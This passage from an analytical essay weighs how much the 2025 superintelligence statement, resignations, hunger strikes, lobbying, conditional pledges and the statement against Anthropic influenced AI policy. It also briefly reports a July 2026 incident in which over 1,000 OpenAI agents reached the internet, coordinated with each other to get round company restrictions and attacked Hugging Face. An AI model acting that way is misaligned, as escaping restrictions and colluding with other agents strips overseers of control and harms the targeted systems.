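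The limits would need a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published the company's scores and offered to collaborate. But he thought that companies could easily game the measure and that it missed much of what makes models capable. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

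The two companies were at least arguing about how to measure a limit, which the 2025 statement never specified, but neither had agreed to a limit by early December.

### How much the statement contributed

The best evidence that the statement reached a legislature is a bill about data centres. On 25 March 2026, almost six months before he unveiled the ban, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs and electricity prices, among other things. The opening findings, which set out why the bill is needed, list sixteen warnings and predictions about AI. The last quotes the 2025 demand in full and credits it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders".

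The example before it in the bill quotes the 2023 pause letter at even greater length. Critics had dismissed that letter as a failure, but Senator Sanders was still using it to justify legislation three years later. However, a quotation in a bill shows only that the drafters found it useful. Most of the other examples are remarks by billionaires and chief executives, and Sanders would very probably have introduced the bill without either letter.

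When Sanders and Casar announced the ban, they cited that summer's incidents and didn't mention the 2025 statement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also listed promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay work if it got ahead of their safeguards, and accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. In August, Casar had already led a group of House Democrats who wanted to question the companies' executives about the break-ins.

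The timing supports the sponsors' account. In March Sanders knew of the statement and asked for a moratorium on data centres. In September, after the incidents, he asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Rapid progress in AI and the executives' calls for restraint probably mattered too. The employees' letter came out five weeks before the announcement, although its signatories wanted the option to slow down rather than a ban.

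The incidents don't fully explain why the sponsors chose to ban superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and an obvious response would have been stricter rules for testing. The idea of forbidding a more advanced kind of AI may have come from the 2025 statement, which Sanders's office had quoted, or from ControlAI, whose British draft existed by May 2026 and also restricts "precursors" to superintelligence. That shared word hints at contact between the drafters but doesn't prove it, because laws on chemical weapons and drugs use the same term.

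In Britain, ControlAI's lobbying explains the bill better than the statement or the incidents do. The group started its campaign ten months before the statement appeared and drafted the bill before the July break-ins. The statement still helped ControlAI's allies argue their case. In the Lords debate of 29 January, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee cited its 800 prominent signatories and more than 100,000 others as evidence of global momentum. Lord Clement-Jones described a very similar demand but attributed it to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal he had joined, so he may have confused the two.

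At least one British politician signed the statement and later argued for a law. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he signed because preventing superintelligence was the common-sense response to the risk of extinction. He wants Britain to ban it at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. His years of work on nuclear weapons probably led him both to sign the statement and to write the article. He was retiring from the House of Lords when he wrote it. Neither Sanders nor Casar cites a signature of his own as a reason for the American bill.

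The Pro-Human AI Declaration shares wording with the 2025 statement, which is strong evidence that it drew on the statement because the Future of Life Institute published the statement and endorsed the declaration. The shared wording alone would be weaker evidence, since *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, a separate appeal on AI and human dignity, contains nearly the same clause, and a later drafter could have found the phrase there. The declaration is still the clearest product of the 2025 statement, but it isn't binding either.

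Guterres's "responsible pacing" and the executives' calls to "pace the frontier" during the UN week resemble the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, far more than a call for prohibition, which suggests that the wording did not come from the 2025 statement. The UN's scientific panel also gave its warning after the Hugging Face attack. No known evidence connects the 2025 statement to the declaration by 22 countries, the White House accord or OpenAI's proposed limits. Without the statement, British MPs would probably still have had a bill to ban superintelligence, and the July break-ins would still have given Sanders and Casar a reason to act, though they might have asked for something less than a permanent ban.

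## Actions that cost more than a signature

People who fear superintelligence have also quit their jobs, gone on hunger strike, blocked office doors and paid for election campaigns. These sacrifices are better evidence of conviction than a signature, but they don't necessarily restrain anyone building AI.

| Action | What it costs | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning | Salary, and sometimes shares | Only the person who leaves |
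| Hunger strike | Health | Nobody |
| Civil disobedience | Arrest and possible prosecution | Nobody |
| Campaign donations | Money | Nobody directly, though the winner can vote on laws |
| Lobbying | Years of staff time | Everyone in the country, if a bill passes |
| Conditional signature | Nothing until enough people sign, then whatever they promised | The signers, usually only by reputation |
| Company promise to pause | Sales and a technical lead, if the company ever pauses | The company, until it changes the policy |

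### Resignations and forgone pay

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle human-level AI responsibly. The company wanted departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down the following month and he kept the shares, but he had expected to lose them, so his refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity. It also helped to free other former employees from the same terms.

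Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a post accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had worked there for four months, and employees must stay for six before any shares vest. His would have started to vest shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Coxon did keep shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

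The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Three days after the post, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, credits both the resignation and the executives' calls with a surge in public attention to AI risk. It is unclear whether Coxon influenced the executives, since that summer's break-ins had already put them under pressure.

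Coxon probably had little to do with the Sanders bill. Sanders publicly agreed with him and promised a ban on superintelligence soon, but had announced that plan on 3 September, before Coxon resigned.

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he believes what he wrote, not that Anthropic did something wrong. He told Mills he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

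Leaving also hurts the cause in some ways, because a worried researcher who quits gives up any say in how the company trains its models, and the company may hire someone less worried. Hubinger stayed, and could agree with Coxon in public while continuing to work on the problem. Staying is reasonable for someone who thinks the company will build superintelligence with or without them, though it also lets them keep their salary.

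### Hunger strikes and arrests

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company's managers and staff to stop their work immediately. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that he took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, and that two other men had begun hunger strikes that month.

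Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London, asked only that Demis Hassabis state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Reichstadter after 30 days. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wanted the company to stop using AI to improve AI, stop training models, and put at least 80 percent of its "cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty". TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports eight conditions and says Callender would stop if any one was met. Several people joined the fast for a day on Thanksgiving. There is no sign that Anthropic changed its plans.

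A hunger strike can put pressure on a company or draw public attention. Pressure works best on a government that is holding the striker prisoner, because people will blame it for a death in its custody. Anthropic has no such responsibility for a striker on the pavement, and Callender was asking it to give up most of its business. Trazzi's demand suited the tactic better, because Hassabis could have met it by saying one sentence.

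Police had already arrested Reichstadter for barricading OpenAI's doors, and during his hunger strike he told Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that he was still facing the legal consequences. Other members of Stop AI, the protest group behind that blockade, also faced charges and hoped to use their trial to put the danger of extinction before a jury. In November 2025, an investigator for the defence walked onto a stage in San Francisco to hand Sam Altman a subpoena.

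*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed and arrested them. The protesters got press coverage and faced criminal cases, but OpenAI continued as before.

Few people in the movement go this far. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent the problem seems to AI safety advocates and how open they are to drastic measures. A sincere person wants the action that is most likely to work, which needn't be the one that hurts most. Someone who expected a blockade to achieve nothing, or to turn people against the cause, would avoid it however frightened they were. So although a sceptic could take the gap as a sign that advocates don't believe their own warnings, it is also consistent with sincerity.

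### Money and lobbying

The largest sums in the 2026 midterms came from opponents of strict state AI rules. Their group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

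In an early test in North Carolina in March 2026, a political committee linked to Public First Action spent more than $1 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, against Nida Allam, a challenger from her left. Foushee won narrowly. The money may have made the difference, but so may many other things. Allam made an issue of the spending, which let her tell voters that an AI company was paying for her opponent's advertising. A donor who wants AI regulated can therefore look to voters much like one who doesn't.

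Anthropic's gift is also hard to see as a sacrifice. The company could easily afford it, and rules that Anthropic already follows might burden its competitors more than they burden Anthropic. An employee who gives away a year's pay sends a clearer signal with far less money.

ControlAI's work in Britain cost less than either campaign and has produced more visible results. Leticia García Martínez, who ran much of it, described the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She and her colleagues wrote to parliamentarians they had never met, asked for meetings and explained the danger in person. Very few had been briefed on it before. About a third of those they met went on to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

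The campaign led to Alex Sobel's bill, which the government refused to back, so ControlAI hasn't produced any binding rules yet either. But the people who sign ControlAI's list can vote on laws, and its staff can go back to them with an amendment. Keeping up those relationships takes paid staff, which is why an open letter is so much cheaper.

### Signatures that wait for others

Some people would act if enough others did, but an ordinary petition requires them to commit without knowing whether others will. A conditional signature removes the risk of acting alone. Suppose 500 researchers at a company would each refuse to work on superintelligence, but only if at least 100 colleagues refused too. Nobody refuses, because nobody is willing to go first. If they can instead sign a promise to refuse that takes effect only when 101 people have signed, each can sign safely, because nobody has to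 refuse until at least 100 colleagues have made the same promise.

The organiser has to keep the names secret until then, or managers could punish the first signers. The website for Nate Soares's book on superintelligence uses conditional signatures for a protest. Visitors can pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version called a dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organiser pays everyone who did. In the example, a researcher who expects the effort to fail would still sign to collect the payment, and enough people might reason this way to reach the number. The organiser needs money to make the offer, and the payment also attracts people who don't care about the cause, which matters if the list is meant to show who is sincere.

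Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee that people keep their promise. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed. It reached that number in February 2016, but five years later only a minority of the signers had moved. They had the assurance they needed that others would come, but moving was still expensive and nobody could make them do it.

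Refusing to work for a company or invest in it is a simpler commitment because one person can keep it without anyone else's help. Its effect depends on whether the company can replace that person. About a dozen Google employees resigned during the 2018 protests over Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Skilled AI researchers were scarce, and keeping them was worth much more to Google than the contract.

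Investors are much easier to replace. A 1999 study by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on their share prices. When some investors sell for moral reasons, others buy the same shares at nearly the same price. Divestment may still embarrass a company or encourage politicians to act against it, as an open letter does.

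### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for stronger models. The company promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, calls this the only commitment in the document that bound the company, since the rest described process. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, also understood it as a promise to stop building systems Anthropic couldn't control.

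Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, and replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out public goals that the company grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because the world could be in more danger if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took the lead. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop alone is only useful if a company keeps it when others don't stop.

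Heidy Khlaaf, also of the AI Now Institute, was less surprised by the change. She thinks Anthropic has always fallen short on preventing harm because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

The promise did some good before Anthropic withdrew it. In May 2025 the company added stricter protections against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the policy. Anthropic never had to pause under the policy, so we don't know whether it would have. In November 2026 it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Whether the old promise would have required a pause then would have depended on how good Anthropic's safeguards were, which the company would have judged itself.

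The policy was a tied-hands commitment, but Anthropic openly rewrote it before it ever had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and got some bad publicity as a result. Nine months later, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A company could bind itself more firmly by putting down a deposit that it would lose if it trained a forbidden model, or by giving an outside body the legal right to stop the training, but no frontier company has done either.

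Anthropic's current offer is conditional. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the slowdown the company suggested in June 2026 depended on its peers agreeing and on someone enforcing it. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that after Coxon resigned, a spokesperson still cited the scaling policy as a guide to when the company should slow down. OpenAI has never acted on a different conditional promise, made in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

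These offers resemble conditional signatures, but no one collects the companies' promises, and no agreed number of signers or date would bring them into force. Each company can therefore repeat its offer for years while the condition stays unmet.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement alleges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

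The signatories were an odd group. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that Max Tegmark's name appears next to Guillaume Verdon's, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed. The list grew quickly. It had about 430 names by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 five days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

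Most of these people gave up nothing by signing. A few, such as Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf, may have gained from it, since they help run other AI companies. A shared bias can't explain why both Verdon and Tegmark signed, just as it couldn't for Bannon and Rice in 2025, but Verdon and Tegmark may have had opposite complaints. Someone who wants faster progress can object to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation, and someone who wants a ban can object that it lobbied for too little.

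Anthropic did weaken the pledge, as the statement says, but not "quietly", since it published the new policy and explained it to a national magazine. Whether Anthropic is unsafe depends on what it is compared with. It may be safer than its rivals and still be doing something reckless, and the signatories don't say which companies, if any, they consider safe.

The sale went ahead without visible damage. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous share sale. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

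The statement may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what the price would have been without it. But the signatories gave investors little reason to sell. Anthropic had already told investors about its research on self-improvement, and some could read the charge that it was racing to be first as a reason to buy. The statement also came late for changing their minds, because large investors usually place their orders before the day a company sets its offer price. It may have more influence on people Anthropic wants to hire or legislators it lobbies, but it is too early to tell.

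### Whether sacrifice persuades people

The best field evidence that personal cost makes an advocate more persuasive comes from a programme in 58 Connecticut towns in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels (Kraft-Todd et al., 2018). Volunteers who had installed panels themselves through the programme recruited 63 percent more households than those who hadn't. In follow-up experiments, people who heard that an organiser had installed panels were more likely to think the organiser really believed in them.

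The towns weren't randomly assigned, so keener volunteers could explain some of the difference, though the experiments support the researchers' explanation. Conversely, Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) found that people trusted a climate scientist's advice on saving energy less when they learned that the scientist used a lot of energy at home.

In both cases the advocates did, or failed to do, what they were asking of others. Coxon's resignation fits that pattern, because he stopped doing the work he was warning about. A hunger striker also shows conviction, but without asking others to fast, so bystanders can see that the striker is desperate but have no example to follow.

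Disruptive protest can reduce support for a movement. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments, published in 2020 as *The Activist's Dilemma*, in which people read about protesters who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Participants thought these tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters who used them. The dilemma is that the same tactics attract attention and put pressure on institutions, which a quiet march may fail to do.

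Those experiments measured how people reacted to a single description, usually of a movement they already had views about. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found more encouraging results for activists when they surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. A blockade of OpenAI might likewise make the Future of Life Institute look reasonable, but the effect in Britain was small, and Friends of the Earth was already well known before the protests.

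Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme tactics as those that harm or greatly disrupt other people. The students in OpenAI's office come closer to that definition than Callender does, since hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. The study's results are therefore a better argument against human barricades than against hunger strikes.

### Whether signing displaces further action

A common worry about petitions is that people who sign feel they have done their part and do nothing else. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested this in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). In one experiment, people on a Canadian campus received a free poppy, the symbol of support for war veterans. Some wore it visibly, and others took it privately in an envelope. Someone then asked both groups to donate to veterans. Those who had taken the poppy privately gave more than twice as much on average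 as those wearing it.

The researchers argue that a public token already satisfies the wish to look good, so the wearer has less reason to give, while a private token makes people think about their own values and want to act consistently with them. When the researchers prompted public supporters to think about how the cause matched their values, the difference in giving disappeared.

This experiment doesn't prove that signing displaces action, though it is often cited as proof. People wearing poppies gave no less than people who had received none. Public support didn't lead to more help, which is disappointing for an organiser, but that doesn't mean the organiser would have been better off without that support.

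Older research found that making a small request first can make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners in California to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of the homeowners who had not been contacted before, 17 percent agreed. Nearly half agreed if a different visitor had asked them two weeks earlier to sign a petition, even one about keeping California beautiful.

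Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013) found something similar online. People who signed a petition on gun control were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards. Those who chose not to sign gave more to an unrelated charity, as if to make up for it. Lee and Hsieh let people decide whether to sign, so the signers may have cared more to begin with. Freedman and Fraser avoided this problem by choosing at random whom to approach and counting everyone they asked, including those who refused to sign.

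A petition can have its largest effect on the people who collect the signatures. Daniel Carpenter and Colin Moore (2014) studied American petitions against slavery in the 1830s and found that women who canvassed for signatures gained skills and contacts that many later used in other campaigns, including the one for women's rights. An online form gives hardly anyone that experience, because the organisers email the famous signatories and everyone else finds the page on their own.

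The purpose of the 2025 superintelligence statement is to make names public, and public tokens of support had the least effect in the poppy experiment. Organisers could borrow from the experiment's other conditions by asking signers to explain why the cause matters to them. The employees' letter of July 2026 did something similar by publishing signers' comments.

Team Human, a campaign that the Center for AI Safety launched with popular YouTube creators in autumn 2026, links signing to further action. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks signers for a postcode to send each signature to the person's own representative, and directs new signers to a page of further actions. It also promises to deliver the list to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels "this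 fall". The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people probably subscribe to several of the channels.

A legislator has more reason to notice 500 names from their own district than 70,000 from around the world. But organisers deliver the names, so delivery doesn't show that signers are willing to do more than sign. To find out, an organiser would have to count how many signers later called a legislator, gave money or came to a meeting, and compare them with similar people who hadn't been asked to sign. No organiser of a major AI statement appears to have published such a comparison.
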